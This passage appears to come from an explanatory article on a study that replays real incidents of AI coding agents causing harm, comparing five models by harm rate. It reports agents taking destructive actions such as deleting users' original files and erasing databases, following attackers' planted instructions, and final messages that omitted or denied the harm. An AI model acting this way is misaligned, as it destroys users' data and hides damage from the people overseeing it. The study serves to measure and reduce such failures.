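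ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 tests, but not all under the same conditions. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 tests, or 53%. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in another 23, and the last 16 reproduced it only after the researchers changed the test, for instance by allowing more turns or adding a missing detail about the product. The 53% figure better indicates whether recent models still make these mistakes, though stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already available by November.

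### Comparing systems in the same test

Replay makes comparisons fairer because every model gets the same task, files and permissions, and a program decides whether harm occurred. A model's popularity and whether its users notice the damage don't affect the result. The table shows the share of sessions with harm. The second column leaves out tests that involve an attacker, so it measures behavioural failure more closely.

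| Model | All 108 tests | 48 tests without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% |

Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks better than GPT-5.6-sol across all tests because it never followed an attacker's planted instructions, but it looks slightly worse when tests with attackers are excluded. Each model ran each test only three times, so small gaps between models are unreliable. The choice of test explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for the choice of model.

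A fair comparison also requires the same tests. The researchers later tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, but a safety filter and a setup error left usable results for only 63 of the 108 tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of those sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models on the same 63 tests. It had also built the original tests, so the result is worth checking with tests built by someone else.

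Most of these runs used a simple harness made for the study. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the destructive tests in two real products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts skipped. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same test, where iCloud had replaced the user's files with empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the Replit test, both products stopped to ask for permission.

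In the tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), compared with 18 of 49 (37%) for GPT-5.6-luna. Users may not report harm they aren't told about, so a count of bug reports could make Gemini look safer than it is.

Replay still can't give a failure rate for real use, because Wang and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already caused harm, and aimed to cover many kinds of incident, however rare. Suppose a model erases the database in half of the sessions where the tests and the live site share one. It will cause five such losses per million sessions if one real session in 100,000 has that setup, and 500 if one in 1,000 does. A company could estimate how common the setup is by searching its own session logs for projects whose tests use a live database.
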